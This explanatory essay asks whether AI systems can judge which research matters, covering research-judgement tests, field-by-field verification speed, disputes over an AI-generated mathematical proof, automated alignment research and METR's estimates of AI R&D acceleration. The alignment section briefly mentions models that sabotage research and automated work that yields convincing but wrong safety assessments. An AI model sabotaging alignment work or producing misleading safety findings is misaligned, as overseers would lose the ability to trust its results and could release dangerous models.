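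Models may become better judges than people, too. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher's choice led the work off course for a while. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

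The 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. The improvement between models is more informative, though with 129 cases it is only about two standard errors. Later results point the same way, since Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts in TasteVal.

The consequences of all these choices were visible within hours or days. To show that a model predicts importance over twenty years better than people do, researchers need outcomes from twenty years later. They could use old papers and a model whose training data ends before those papers came out, but such a model would have much less to learn from than current ones. A judge that does well on papers from 2006 might also do badly on research that machines write in 2026.

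### What each field can check

These replies are strongest in fields that have quick tests, so how strong the argument is depends on the field. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a clear measure improved. In normal science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they mostly have to evaluate an argument by thinking about it.

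He counts both mathematics and biology as normal science, but they differ greatly in how quickly an AI system can learn that it was wrong:

| Field | What a system can check quickly | What takes longer | How much weak scores limit progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked mathematics | Whether a formal proof is correct | Whether the proof leads to new understanding | Very little for proofs, more for choosing problems |
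| Machine learning experiments | Whether a method improves a chosen measure | Whether it works at larger scale and others adopt it | Little when the measure is a good one |
| Laboratory biology | Whether an effect appears in cells | Whether it helps patients | Moderately, because each real test is slow |
| Social science | Whether an analysis reproduces, and sometimes whether a survey result replicates | Whether the finding holds in other settings | Moderately for truth, more for importance |
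| Conceptual work | Whether an argument contradicts itself | Whether its conclusion is right | Heavily |

Progress in machine learning can be fast when no judge is needed. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

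In social science, quickly replicating a finding or accurately forecasting whether it will replicate doesn't show whether the finding matters. The problem is worst for conceptual work, because if nobody can establish which arguments were right, a developer can't train a judge on outcomes or measure how weak the judge is.

### Correct proofs of disputed importance

Automatic proof checking makes mathematics the best case for automated research. It is also part of why mathematics appeals to AI companies, according to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* (2026). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the debate over credit that followed and ask whether mathematics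 could end up "solved", as many people say chess has been.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

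According to the signatories, solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies, they say, often announce solutions in a rush, before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited earlier work. Solving a hard problem may be a weaker sign of insight when a model does it, and a judge tested only on human papers can go wrong for the same reason.

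Other mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the objections "will not age well". He points out that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He suggests that groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't simply ask for the answers they need, because nobody can work out what to ask without understanding the subject.

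More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. None of these arguments depends on finding a mistake in a proof. Nguyen may be right, but the evidence would be mathematicians learning new methods from AI proofs and using them elsewhere, which will take years. A proof checker can't provide that evidence, so a system that chooses its own problems still needs a judge of their importance.

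### When a misjudged result is costly

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Carlsmith wants to automate it because AI could speed up the development of more capable models, leaving slow and scarce human researchers too little time to make them safe.

Carlsmith expects some of this work to be no harder to evaluate than other normal science. For example, researchers can run an experiment to test whether a training method makes a model more honest. Other questions are conceptual, such as whether evidence from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop and test better ways of evaluating the conceptual work. He thinks this has a real chance of succeeding, though he also worries about models that sabotage the research.

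Weak judgement could do harm even without sabotage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, because it involves many "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise. A developer might then release a dangerous model by mistake.

A funder can accept many failed grants if a few succeed, but a safety case may depend on every one of its findings, in which case a good average is not enough. Suppose it relies on 20 findings, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious error that reviewers miss. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one finding has such an error.

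A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* sees a lasting difference between alignment and capabilities work. Developers can eventually use measures such as revenue to check whether a model is more capable, and they can try again if it isn't. Alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and a bad enough failure might leave no second chance. The contrast is overstated for experimental alignment work, which also has measurable results, but it fits conceptual questions well.

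Anthropic has more encouraging evidence. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in alignment, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor's own performance set a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set a ceiling. The score was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

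The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this is strong evidence that AI can do alignment research when the results can be clearly scored. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic could calculate the ceiling only because it had the correct answers. People supervising a model that knows more than they do won't have those answers, so they will need another way to tell whether the method works.

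### What Anthropic's 26% measures

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

This shows that staff quickly came to let Claude direct a substantial part of the work. But the estimate measures only who led the work, not its results, so we can't tell from it whether Claude directed the work well. The estimate also relies on Anthropic's own models to judge who was leading. And if staff mostly hand over work whose results are easy to check, the figure is weak evidence about Claude's ability to choose important problems.

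How fast models improve is a better test, because it is an outcome. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

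*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that weak judgement will soon hold back AI development. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where even people who hold that view would expect fast progress. Testing the view would require measuring how much AI speeds up a field where outcomes take a long time to appear.
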